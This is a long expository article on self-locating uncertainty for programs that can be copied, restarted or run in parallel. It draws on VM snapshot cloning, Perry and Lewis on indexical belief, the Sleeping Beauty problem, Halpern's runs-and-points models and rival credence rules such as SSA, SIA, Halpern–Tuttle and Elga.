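# Self-locating uncertainty for agents that can be copied, restarted or run in parallel

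## What it means for an agent not to know which instance it is

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who one is, where one is or what time it is. A person who wakes in the dark and cannot tell the hour has a mild form of it. A computer program can have a much more severe form, because an operator can copy it together with its whole memory, restart it from a saved state or run many copies at once. Such a program may have a complete and correct description of the world and still not know which of the running copies it is. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have proposed rival rules for what it should then believe, and these rules often give different probabilities for the same situation.

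### A program on two machines

Suppose a program is running on machine A. At noon an operator pauses it, copies its saved state to machine B, and resumes it on both machines at 12:05. The plan was already in the program's memory before the pause. There are now two instances of the program. An instance is one running copy of an agent over a stretch of time, with its own inputs and memory. Until new input arrives, both instances have identical memories and run the same code.

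Each instance knows that the operator made one copy, and that a program with exactly its memories is running on machine A and another on machine B. It may also know which building each machine is in and even what input each will get next. But it does not know which is true, "I am on machine A" or "I am on machine B". Its memory favours neither, because the instance on the other machine has the same memories, including the memory of having been on A.

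Cloud providers routinely make copies like this. *Working with snapshots*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the service saves the memory and disk of a fully started application, then launches any number of small virtual machines (software imitations of a computer) from that snapshot. In each one, the application resumes exactly where the snapshot left off. The AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2022) notes that such clones share even the contents of their CPU registers. Providers do this to start applications faster. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports restores in as little as 4 milliseconds, whereas an ordinary start can take up to a minute. But if a random-number generator was seeded before the snapshot, every clone can produce the same "random" numbers, and therefore the same supposedly unique database keys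 and the same encryption keys.

Under the UAPI Group's technical specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the host gives each virtual machine a random 128-bit number. The number changes whenever someone clones the machine or restores it to an earlier state, and stays the same through an ordinary pause or reboot. A program that checks the number can therefore detect a cloning or a restore, but it cannot tell whether it is on A or on B unless it also has a list of which machine got which number. Brooker and colleagues, who contributed a counter to Linux for the same purpose, similarly note that the counter marks a generation and that working out the right identity for a machine is a separate problem. New input can thus make the two memories different without ending the uncertainty. To end it, the instance must be able to connect the input, such as a label on the machine, with one of the two places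 in its description of the world.

### At the same time, or one after another

The instances on A and B run in parallel, but instances can also run one after another on a single machine. Suppose the operator restores the saved state on Monday, lets the program run for an hour, discards everything it has written, and restores the same saved state on Tuesday. The program starts with the same memory both times, so it does not know which day it is.

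A program that wakes on successive days could locate itself with a clock but not with a machine label, and the reverse is true for parallel instances. Successive awakenings also have a causal order, since what the program does on Monday may change the world it wakes to on Tuesday. Engineers also treat the two problems separately. Moving a running virtual machine to other hardware can disturb its clock without creating a second copy, while cloning one on the same host creates a second copy without disturbing the clock. The UAPI Group therefore reserves the generation number for copying and restoring, and refers programs that need to detect a disturbed clock to a different device.

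Real cases can mix the two. In the two-machine example, the last moment before noon is strictly a third candidate, because the program's memory at that moment is exactly what the operator saved. A resumed instance can rule it out only if it gets a signal that the pause has ended.

### Why knowing the world is not enough

John Perry found the same gap in ordinary life. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realizing that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and saw to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no name or description can replace the "I". Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless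 he also believed that he was John Perry. The same is true of "now". A professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon sits in his office at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (David Lewis, 1979) describes a case in which the ignorance cannot come from missing an ordinary fact, as it might for the shopper and the professor. Two gods inhabit one world and know every truth about what that world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each therefore lacks knowledge that no further fact about the world could supply. Lewis conceded that one might wonder how gods could get into this position, and suggested that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well and so cannot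 identify their own viewpoint. For a copied program, having the same memories as another copy is enough to leave it unable to tell which one it is.

Some philosophers, whom Lewis calls haecceitists, would object that there is a second possible world, exactly like the first in every quality, in which the gods have traded places. On their view, a god who does not know which mountain he is on does not know which of these worlds is actual. Lewis replies that even if the second world is possible and the god knows he is not in it, he could still be on either mountain in his own world, for all he knows. The same reply applies to machines A and B.

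A more recent objection is that the puzzle is only an instance of Gottlob Frege's older puzzle about people who don't realise that two names refer to the same thing. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve Frege's puzzle but not this one. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can look it up, whereas the instance on B is assumed to have all the objective information already. Perry, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), still holds that there are, at least in the sense he intended.

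The gods and the program therefore lack a belief about their position in a world. Lewis adapts a device of W. V. Quine's for stating such beliefs. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. A possible world may contain one such cat safe on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws, so the world alone does not capture what the cat wants. Quine suggested pairing the world with a marked point in it. Lewis prefers to mark an inhabitant, in case two inhabitants occupy the same place at the same time. This precaution is useful for programs, since two instances can run on the same hardware.

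A centered hypothesis describes a world and marks a time and an instance in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this to a map with a "you are here" arrow. The hypothesis must mark the time as well as the instance. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he spends the whole night of 13 February 1978 awake, but who at 3:49 in the morning does not know that it is 3:49.

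### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A self-locating credence is a credence in a centered hypothesis, such as that I am the instance on B. The program in the two-machine case has two centered hypotheses about the same world, and its credences in them must add up to 1. Giving each 1/2 is the obvious choice, though nothing said so far requires it.

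The standard rule for updating credences is conditionalization. After an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in a hypothesis H is its old credence in H conditional on E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Suppose the program starts with credence 1/2 for each machine and knows that a disk test fails with probability 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B. It runs the test, which fails. Its old credence was 0.05 in "I am on A and the test fails" and 0.20 in "I am on B and the test fails", so its new credence in being on A is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Lewis, in *Why Conditionalize*, adds that the evidence must include everything the agent has newly learned and nothing else.

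Self-locating credences make a practical difference even when every fact about the world is fixed. Lewis borrows from Perry the example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, who has read a biography of himself among other things. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on an upper floor at Stanford and has to go down to get out; the other is on a low floor of the Widener library and has to go up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four possible worlds, and Lingens may be either man in each, so he has eight cases to weigh. In the world where both men go down, Lingens gets out if he is at Stanford but not if he is at Widener. If his credence in being at Stanford is 0.7, he has a 0.7 chance of getting out by going down, and he could not get that figure from credences about worlds alone.

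Lewis thought that replacing worlds with centered worlds changes the theory of rational choice very little, since probabilities and utilities attach to the new possibilities just as they did to the old. This seems right for credences at a single moment. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, finds that the mathematics of probability needs no special changes for centered hypotheses, and that the apparent trouble comes with conditionalization. Before noon, the program was certain that it was on machine A, but at five past it should no longer be certain. Conditionalization cannot produce this change because it never lowers a credence of 1, whatever the evidence.

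### The Sleeping Beauty problem

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) presents a puzzle that has become the standard test for rules about self-locating credence. Researchers put a person to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin lands Tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. She knows all this in advance. When she first wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads?

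On waking she has three centered hypotheses to consider:

| Name | Coin | Day |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Heads | Monday |
| T1 | Tails | Monday |
| T2 | Tails | Tuesday |

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, T1 and T2 are the first and second wakings if the coin lands tails. They belong to the same possible world and differ only in which time is marked as the present. Because Beauty cannot tell one waking from the other, she must give the same answer on both.

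One answer is 1/2, because she knew that the coin was fair and has learned nothing new, since she was already sure that she would wake. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow Heads. Elga defends 1/3. He traces the problem's name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already published the problem in 1997, arguing for two answers without choosing between them.

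Elga specifies that the drug resets the sleeper's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep. For a program, that is a restore from a saved state. Suppose an operator saves the program on Sunday and tosses a coin. After Heads, he restores it on Monday only. After Tails, he restores it on Monday, discards the day's changes, and restores it again on Tuesday. In a parallel version, he restores it on one machine after Heads and on two machines at once after Tails. Elga points out that the sleeper only has to believe the set-up is as described, so the drug doesn't have to exist.

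### Why an agent inside its world meets the question

Much of the theory of ideal agents leaves out uncertainty about which instance an agent is. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He is not part of the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is made of the same kind of parts. That world is much larger than she is, so it may contain other copies of her.

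AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is an agent like Alexei. It has one stream of inputs and one stream of outputs, and each of its hypotheses is a rule that predicts the next input from the inputs and outputs so far. "My next input" means whatever arrives next on the input stream. An agent defined this way never has to ask which instance it is, because the definition already fixes its place. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes AIXI as treating the environment as if it had a slot for the agent to fit into.

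A program that has been copied can know what input each copy will receive and still have no probability for its own next input. Suppose the same program is running on machines A and B, and it knows that the operator is about to send a 0 to A and a 1 to B. Its description of the world predicts both inputs with certainty but gives no probability for "my next input is 1". To get one, the program needs a credence about which machine it is on. If it assigns 1/2 to each machine, the probability is 1/2, and if it assigns 0.8 to machine A, the probability is 0.2. An agent that has to predict its own inputs, and might have copies, therefore has to assign credences about where it is.

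MIRI lists anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about "how many copies of yourself exist", among the open problems of building a world model from the inside. It also lists the problem of learning a world model that includes oneself. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent might keep its knowledge of itself separate from its hypotheses about the universe and connect them with a "bridging hypothesis", though they are not sure that this is the right structure. A centered hypothesis provides part of this connection by picking out one instance in the world as oneself, but it does not determine how much credence each candidate instance should get.

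Anyone building such an agent or checking its beliefs first has to specify which histories are possible and at which moments in them the agent would have the same memory. The agent may then divide its credence equally among the instances it could be, or give more to those with shorter descriptions. It needs a rule for revising these credences after memory loss or duplication, and a way to predict its next experience when it is about to be copied. It also has to decide whether experience can be evidence of how many copies there are. Long-term learning is even harder if the environment copies and deletes the learner. The agent's credences have to guide its choices, and bets are one way to test them. AI agents already go through memory resets, forked sessions and rollbacks, and researchers can test how language models answer the same questions.

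## Writing the situation down as runs, points and local states

To work out what a copied or restarted program should believe, we first need to list everything that could have happened to it and what it would remember in each case. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) describe a general way to make such a list in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and use it for card games, logic puzzles and computer networks. The list contains no probabilities, so people who disagree about them can still start from the same list.

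### From states to information sets

The procedure has four steps.

1. Decide what each agent's local state contains. The local state is all the information the agent has at a given moment, including its memory. A poker player's local state might hold her cards, the bets so far and what she knows about the other players' habits.
2. Put everything else that matters into the state of the environment, such as the day of the week or the result of a coin toss. The environment's state and the local states of the n agents together form a global state, written (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ).
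3. Write down the runs. A run r is one complete possible history, that is, a function that gives a global state r(m) for each time m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system is the set of all the runs.
4. Compare the agent's local states across the runs. A point (r, m) is a run together with a time, and rᵢ(m) is agent i's local state there. The information set of i at (r, m) contains every point (r′, m′) for which r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).

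An agent knows a statement at a point if the statement is true at every point in its information set there. It therefore knows whatever is true in all the runs. An operator who models a copied program with the copying in every run has assumed that the program knows about the plan to copy it. If the program might not know, the system also needs runs in which nobody copies it.

The times in a run come from an external clock, which the agents may be unable to read. The clock need not measure hours. For poker, one tick per bet is enough.

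The first step takes the most judgement, and Fagin and colleagues call finding a good representation more of an art than a science. In one of their examples, a sender repeatedly transmits one bit over an unreliable line until an acknowledgement arrives. They give the sender only four local states, which record whether its bit is 0 or 1 and whether the acknowledgement has arrived. They left out a count of the messages sent because their analysis didn't need it. As a result, a sender that is still waiting has the same local state in round 3 as in round 30, so in the model it does not know which round it is.

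### Synchrony and perfect recall

A system is synchronous for an agent if the agent always knows what time it is. Formally, if rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′), then m = m′. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) shows how easily a modeller can lose this property. Alice tosses two coins in turn, and Bob learns how the first one landed only after the second toss. If the modeller leaves Bob's local state empty until he learns something, his state is the same at time 0 and time 1, so he cannot tell whether Alice has made the first toss. If Bob notices time passing, his state at time 1 must contain at least a "tick".

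An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it has the same local state at two points, it has been through the same sequence of local states by both. A state that lasts for several steps in a row counts only once in the sequence. Otherwise, an agent that does not notice time passing could lack perfect recall just because it cannot distinguish one step in a state from three, even though it has not forgotten anything.

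Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, prove several conditions equivalent to perfect recall. One consequence is that if an agent with perfect recall considers a run possible now, it considered that run possible at every earlier time. They also note that perfect recall in general requires an unbounded number of local states, since an agent can have infinitely many histories. A program with a fixed amount of memory therefore cannot have perfect recall in every system.

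### Sleeping Beauty in two runs

Halpern's main model of the Sleeping Beauty problem has two runs, r₁ for Heads and r₂ for Tails. Beauty's local state is b before the experiment, w when she is awake during it, and a afterwards. The environment's state records the outcome of the coin toss.

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (Heads) | b | w | a | |
| r₂ (Tails) | b | w | w | a |

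Beauty has local state w at (r₁, 1), (r₂, 1) and (r₂, 2), which correspond to H1, T1 and T2. These three points are her information set when she wakes. The system is asynchronous because the points are not all at the same time.

Beauty has perfect recall in this model. At (r₁, 1) and (r₂, 1) she has been through b and then w. At (r₂, 2) she has been through b, w and w, which is the same sequence once the repetition is dropped. The model leaves out the sleep between the two wakings, so it contains nothing for her to forget. Halpern points out that the same two runs fit a story without a drug. A person with no sense of time sits through one round if the coin lands Heads and two if Tails, and then someone tells her that the experiment is over. She forgets nothing, but during the experiment she does not know which round it is.

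With sleep added to the model, Beauty is asleep at time 1 and awake at time 2, and after Tails she is asleep again at time 3 and awake again at time 4. If s is the sleeping state, her sequence is b, s, w at the first waking and b, s, w, s, w at the second. Her local state is w both times but the sequences differ, so she no longer has perfect recall. Her waking information set still contains one Heads point and two Tails points.

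Halpern concludes that asynchrony, rather than forgetting, causes the trouble in this problem. The two models support his conclusion, because Beauty is unsure of the time in both, while whether she counts as forgetting depends on whether the modeller includes the sleep.

### Four runs, in which she may learn that it is Monday

Part of Elga's argument for 1/3 concerns what Beauty should believe if she learns that it is Monday. She never learns this in the two-run model, so Halpern adds two runs, r₁* and r₂*, in which her local state on Monday is M, for "awake, and it is Monday".

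| Run | Time 0 | Monday | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (Heads) | b | w | a |
| r₂ (Tails) | b | w | w |
| r₁* (Heads) | b | M | a |
| r₂* (Tails) | b | M | w |

If she finds out the day with probability α, the runs r₁* and r₂* each have probability α/2, and r₁ and r₂ each have probability (1 − α)/2.

On the Monday of r₂*, Beauty is in local state M and can rule out r₁, because she does not find out the day in that run. On Tuesday she has forgotten Monday, and her local state is w, as it is on both days of r₂, so she considers r₁ possible. An agent with perfect recall never considers a run possible after ruling it out. Beauty therefore lacks perfect recall here, even though the model again leaves out the sleep.

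### Marking the instance

Halpern compares points to Lewis's centered worlds, but notes that a point has a time and no designated individual. This doesn't matter in Sleeping Beauty, which has only one agent, but it leads to a wrong answer when there are copies. Suppose a modeller treats the programs on machines A and B as two agents, each with local state w after the copying. By definition, agent A's information set then consists of the points where A itself has local state w. It doesn't include the possibility of being on B, so the program on A counts as knowing where it is.

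We can fix this by letting a point be a triple (r, m, i), where i is an instance that exists at time m in run r. Two points belong to the same information set if their instances have the same local state, even if they are different instances. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lesperance and Levesque (1990) similarly evaluated statements relative to a world, an agent and a time, which let them describe what a robot needs to know from its own perspective to act on an object.

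In the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty, the operator resumes one instance of the program after Heads and two after Tails. The program is in local state b when the operator saves it and w when he resumes it.

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A: b | A: w |
| Tails | A: b | A: w, B: w |

The information set of a resumed instance is {(Heads, 1, A), (Tails, 1, A), (Tails, 1, B)}. Like Beauty's, it has one Heads point and two Tails points, but all three are at time 1. Every instance can know the exact time and still be unsure how the coin landed and where it is running. Halpern's diagnosis of asynchrony therefore fits a program restarted on successive days, but not parallel copies.

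If each instance reads its machine's label at time 2, this set splits in two. An instance that reads "A" could be at (Heads, 2, A) or (Tails, 2, A). An instance that reads "B" can only be at (Tails, 2, B), because no instance runs on B after Heads, so it knows that the coin landed Tails.

Whether perfect recall holds now depends on whether we start the history of the instance on B at the copying. If we do, B has been through only w, while A has been through b, w. The two then have the same local state but different sequences, so perfect recall fails, although neither has lost any memory. If B inherits the history of the saved program, both sequences are b, w and perfect recall holds. The second choice fits B's memory better.

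### Agents that do not know their own name

An instance that cannot tell whether it is on A or B is much like an agent that does not know its own name. Grove (1995), in *Naming and identity in epistemic logic part II*, observes that logics of knowledge for several agents sometimes blur the difference between the agents and the names they use for each other. *When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (2018) gives the example of a broken robot named a and a maintenance robot named b. Robot a may know that b knows that "the robot named a" needs help. But unless a also knows that it is the robot named a, it cannot conclude "b knows that I need help". In the paper's notation, which separates these two kinds of knowledge, ¬Kₐa means "a does not know he is called a".

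Grove and Halpern (1993), in *Naming and Identity in Epistemic Logics Part I*, earlier developed a simpler logic for agents and their names. As Bílková, Christoff and Roy (2021) restate it in *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names*, a naming function gives the set of agents that have each name in each state of the world. Several agents may share a name, and a name may belong to nobody. The logic has operators for "someone named n knows" and "everyone named n knows", but none for "agent i knows". *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020) adds that these models do not assume that every agent is present in every state. Models of copying need to allow for absent agents, since the instance on B exists only after Tails.

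These operators behave differently from ordinary knowledge. After Heads there is no instance on B, so "everyone named B knows that the coin landed Tails" is trivially true. Anyone who audits a program by checking such statements also has to check that the instance exists.

Knowing that one knows can also fail. Suppose only one of two instances, the one on A, has read a certain file. Someone named A then knows what the file contains. But that instance may think it is on B and that the instance on A hasn't read anything. In that case nobody named A knows that someone named A knows the contents. Grove and Halpern also examined the special case in which agents do know their own names. According to Bílková and colleagues, that analysis shows where this kind of self-knowledge comes from in the standard logic.

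In a model with names, the agent is some fixed x that does not know whether the actual state is one where it has the name A or one where it has the name B. In a model with marked points, there is a single run with two places marked in it, and the agent does not know which place it occupies. Lewis and the haecceitists disagreed over the same question about the two gods. The choice matters to anyone who puts prior probabilities on runs, because the model with names turns each run with two copies into two runs. The modeller has to divide the probability between them, and in doing so has already decided how much credence the program should give to each machine.

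A formal language can also include a word for "I". *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023) considers names whose meaning depends on who uses them, such as "ma" for one's mother and "self" for whichever agent uses it. With marked points, "self is on A" is true at (Tails, 1, A) and false at (Tails, 1, B), although the run and the time are the same.

### Choices that change the answer

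A program's local state should contain all the information the program can access and nothing else. If a modeller adds the machine's name from the host's log, which the program cannot read, the model treats every instance as knowing where it is and omits the program's actual uncertainty about its location. If each prompt contains the date but the local state omits it, the model puts Monday's and Tuesday's restarts into one information set and wrongly treats the program as unsure of the date.

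**When the random event occurs.** Halpern notes that very little changes in Sleeping Beauty if the coin toss comes after the first waking. Beauty's waking information set still has three points. But with the later toss, "the coin has already landed Tails" is true only on Tuesday, whereas with an early toss it is true on both days of the Tails run. If she does not know when the toss takes place, the system needs both versions of each run, four in all, because a model with only one version assumes she knows the timing.

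The timing of a coin toss can matter far more when the program is copied. If the program tosses a coin before an operator copies it, both instances remember the same result, and two runs are enough. If each instance tosses its own coin after the copying, there are four runs: both Heads, both Tails, and two in which the results differ. An instance that has seen Heads should be certain that the other saw Heads too in the first case, but should give this a credence of 1/2 in the second if the coins are fair and independent. Cloned virtual machines with a random-number generator seeded before the snapshot are an example of the first case. A modeller who treats their draws as separate tosses will think that duplicate keys are unlikely, although they are certain.

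**Whether a clock is visible.** An agent can see a clock and still not know the time. Halpern discusses an example, due to John Collins, of a prisoner with two clocks, one an hour ahead. The prisoner knows that exactly one is right and gives each a probability of 1/2. The lights go out at midnight if a fair coin lands Heads and stay on if it lands Tails. Suppose the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the lights are on. Either the 11:30 clock is right and the coin lands Heads or Tails, or the 12:30 clock is right and the coin landed Tails. These three cases are equally likely, so his credence in Heads should be 1/3. A modeller who assumed the 11:30 clock was right would leave it at 1/2, because the lights are on before midnight whichever way the coin lands.

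It also matters whether the model allows for the agent seeing a clock. The Halpern–Tuttle rule divides each run's probability among the run's points in the information set. In the two-run model, this gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in H1 and, with an equal split, 1/4 each in T1 and T2. Representing "she learns that it is Monday" by removing T2 raises her credence in Heads to 2/3. In the four-run model, her information set in state M contains only (r₁*, 1) and (r₂*, 1), which are equally likely, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. Halpern uses this difference against Elga's argument, since the probability of Heads given that it is Monday can differ from the probability of Heads after she learns that it is Monday.

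The four-run model also changes what she should believe when she wakes and does not find out the day. Halpern gives 1/2 for Heads, but in his own model the Tuesday of r₂* belongs to the same information set. Including that point, the rule gives (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is 1/3 if she had an even chance of finding out that it was Monday. Her failure to find out is evidence for Tuesday, and so for Tails. Halpern's distinction still holds after this correction, because the probability of Heads given that it is Monday remains 2/3 in this information set.

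**Whether an identifier is visible.** An instance that reads a random number assigned to its machine can't tell which machine it is on if it has no list of which machine got which number. The same is true of the generation numbers of cloned virtual machines. If the numbers are 17 and 52, the model needs two runs, one in which A gets 17 and one in which B does, so that an instance that reads 17 may be on either machine. If the modeller writes down only the first run, the model wrongly treats that instance as certain that it is on A.

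## Dividing credence equally among instances

A list of runs and points shows which instances an agent could be, but it contains no probabilities. The probability of each run is often easy to find. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin gives the Heads run and the Tails run a probability of 1/2 each. Using these probabilities to assign credences to the points of an information set is harder, because Beauty's waking set has one point on the Heads run and two on the Tails run.

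### The Halpern–Tuttle rule and the Elga rule

If every run has at most one point in the information set, an agent can give each point the probability of its run and rescale the results to add up to 1. Halpern compares two ways of extending this to sets with several points on the same run. He and Mark Tuttle proposed one in 1993, and he names the other after Elga because it generalizes Elga's treatment of Sleeping Beauty.

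Let I be the information set, P(r) the prior probability of run r, and n(r) the number of points in I that lie on r. The sums cover every run s with at least one point in I.

- Halpern–Tuttle rule: each point on r gets P(r) / (n(r) × Σ P(s)).
- Elga rule: each point on r gets P(r) / Σ (n(s) × P(s)).

The Halpern–Tuttle rule divides a run's probability among its points, while the Elga rule gives each point the full probability of its run and then normalizes. If the coin lands Heads with probability β, Beauty's credences on waking are as follows.

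| Point | Halpern–Tuttle rule | With a fair coin | Elga rule | With a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | β | 1/2 | β/(2 − β) | 1/3 |
| T1 | (1 − β)/2 | 1/4 | (1 − β)/(2 − β) | 1/3 |
| T2 | (1 − β)/2 | 1/4 | (1 − β)/(2 − β) | 1/3 |

Under the Halpern–Tuttle rule, Beauty's credence in Heads is still β when she wakes, however many wakings follow Tails. Under the Elga rule, each extra waking after Tails lowers her credence in Heads, which is 1/(k + 1) for a fair coin and k wakings after Tails.

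Halpern proves that the rules agree exactly when every run of non-zero probability that passes through the information set has the same number of points there. If that number is n, both formulas reduce to P(r) / (n × Σ P(s)). If a program is certain to be copied once, with one instance on machine A and one on machine B, there is a single run with two points, so either rule gives the program credence 1/2 for each machine. The rules also agree about the prisoner with two clocks, because there is one point per run.

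Anyone checking a program's beliefs can therefore start by counting the points in each run. If the counts are equal, the two rules agree. Halpern notes that they always agree in synchronous systems, because an agent that knows the time can be at only one point of each run. This agreement is no longer guaranteed when a point also marks an instance. In the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty, all three points are at time 1, but the two rules still give 1/2 and 1/3 for Heads.

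### Reference classes

Philosophers usually discuss this choice in terms of observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers that exist in your reference class, the group you count as relevantly similar to yourself. Bostrom (2002), in *Observation Selection Theory*, applies the idea to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's time, so that it also covers uncertainty about what time it is. He imagines an amnesiac who knows that he spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At every moment, the amnesiac should have credence 2/3 that he is in Room 1.

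Suppose run r contains N(r) members of the agent's reference class, and n(r) of them have the agent's current local state. A randomly chosen member of the class in r has that state with probability n(r)/N(r). After conditionalizing on being in that state, the agent has credence in r proportional to P(r) × n(r)/N(r).

If the class contains only instances with the agent's present local state, N(r) equals n(r), and the fraction is 1 for every run that contains one. These runs keep their prior proportions, so SSA gives the same answer as the Halpern–Tuttle rule.

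SSA gives no single answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, because Beauty's credence in Heads depends on the reference class. Suppose the class includes her waking moments in the experiment and k other observer-moments, such as moments from the rest of her life, whichever way the coin lands. Her waking moments in the experiment make up 1/(k + 1) of the class after Heads and 2/(k + 2) after Tails, so her credence in Heads is (k + 2)/(3k + 4). This is 1/2 if k is 0, about 0.43 if k is 1, and about 0.36 if k is 8, and it approaches 1/3 as k grows.

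Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we weight each world in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. If we count the moments with Beauty's present local state, each run gets the weight P(r) × n(r), which is the Elga rule. We get the same result if we start from a wider class, weight each run by N(r), and then apply SSA, because N(r) cancels. Users of SIA therefore don't have to settle how wide the reference class is.

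Bostrom rejects SIA, partly because of his "presumptuous philosopher", who uses it to settle a dispute in physics without an experiment. He also rejects the narrowest reference class. In one of his examples, two equally likely theories each predict three people. The first predicts two black beards and one white, and the second predicts one black and two white. You find that your beard is black. With the narrowest class, your credence in the first theory stays at 1/2, because somebody sees a black beard on either theory. With all three people in the class, it rises to 2/3, which Bostrom considers the right answer.

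This example also counts against the Halpern–Tuttle rule. Suppose an operator starts three identical instances, and a fair coin decides whether one or two of them receive the input 1. An instance that receives a 1 should surely favour the outcome in which two instances do. The Elga rule assigns that outcome a credence of 2/3. The Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves it at 1/2, because it depends only on whether a run contains such an instance, not on how many it contains.

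The Elga rule has its own difficulty, because the number of points depends on how the modeller divides time. Suppose a program runs for two hours after Heads and in two separate one-hour sessions after Tails, with the same local state throughout. The Elga rule gives Heads 1/3 with one point per session, but 1/2 with one point per hour. The Halpern–Tuttle rule gives 1/2 either way. Bostrom requires observer-moments of equal length, which favours counting hours here. He also suggests measuring length by the amount of thought and experience, so a mind running on a faster computer would have more observer-moments per second.

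Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will remain partly subjective even with these constraints. He compares it to the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ.

### Elga's argument for 1/3 and Lewis's reply

Elga doesn't start from a general rule. He asks what Beauty should believe if she learned a little more on waking.

1. Suppose she learns that the coin landed Tails. She then has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so T1 and T2 deserve equal credence.
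2. Suppose instead she learns that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they might as well toss it afterwards. Her credence in Heads should then be 1/2, as it would be for any fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. H1 and T1 therefore deserve equal credence.

All three therefore have credence 1/3. Elga accepts that Beauty's credence in Heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she knew on Sunday that this would happen and has learned nothing new about the world.

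The argument against a credence of 1/2 in Heads depends mainly on the step about Monday. Halpern observes that if H1 and T1 are equal, Heads can have credence 1/2 only if T2 has credence 0, which would be absurd. Someone who rejects the equal division between Monday and Tuesday can therefore still rule out 1/2.

David Lewis defended 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga* (2001). He agreed that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, but argued that Beauty's credence in Heads should change only if she gets new evidence about the coin, and that waking gives her none. She should therefore give 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in Heads rises to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

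This consequence is hard to accept because, if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty is 2/3 confident on Monday that a fair coin will land Heads. Lewis accepted it. He argued that when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she gets evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it.

Brian Weatherson describes the puzzle as a conflict between static and dynamic considerations. 1/3 seems right if we look only at the three possibilities Beauty faces when she wakes, but 1/2 seems right if we ask how her credence should have changed since Sunday.

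Philosophers known as double halfers keep the credence at 1/2 before and after Beauty learns the day. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) defends a "hybrid" view of this kind and argues that it only appears to violate conditionalization.

| View | Credence in Heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

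The difference between Lewis and the double halfers can come from the choice of reference class. Suppose that in the parallel version, which has one instance after Heads and two after Tails, each instance has one observer-moment before it reads its machine's label and one after. If all these moments belong to one class, "I have just read A" is true of one moment in two after Heads and one in four after Tails. An instance that reads "A" should then give Heads 2/3, as Lewis would. If the moments after reading "A" form their own class, the instance should give Heads 1/2.

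In his 2002 chapter, Bostrom works through a case with the same structure, in which people sit in the dark and then see the colour of their beards when the lights come on. He argues that they may change reference class at that point. They learn their beard colour but also lose the information that they are at an early moment, so they need not simply conditionalize on the colour.

Halpern's objection to the Monday step rests on the difference between supposing that it is Monday and learning it. He borrows an example from Thomason to show that the two can lead to different credences even without memory loss. Supposing that his wife is unfaithful, a man who thinks she is much cleverer than he is may consider it very unlikely that he will find out. But if he learns that she is unfaithful, he is certain that he has found out.

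### Rare outcomes with many wakings

Halpern tests the Elga rule on an extreme case. The coin lands Heads with probability 0.99 and Tails with probability 0.01. Beauty wakes once if it lands Heads and 9,900 times if it lands Tails. The Elga rule gives the Heads run a weight of 0.99 × 1, or 0.99, and the Tails run a weight of 0.01 × 9,900, or 99. When Beauty wakes, her credence in Tails is therefore 99/99.99, or about 0.99. Waking up, which she knew would happen, changes her from almost certain of Heads to almost certain of Tails.

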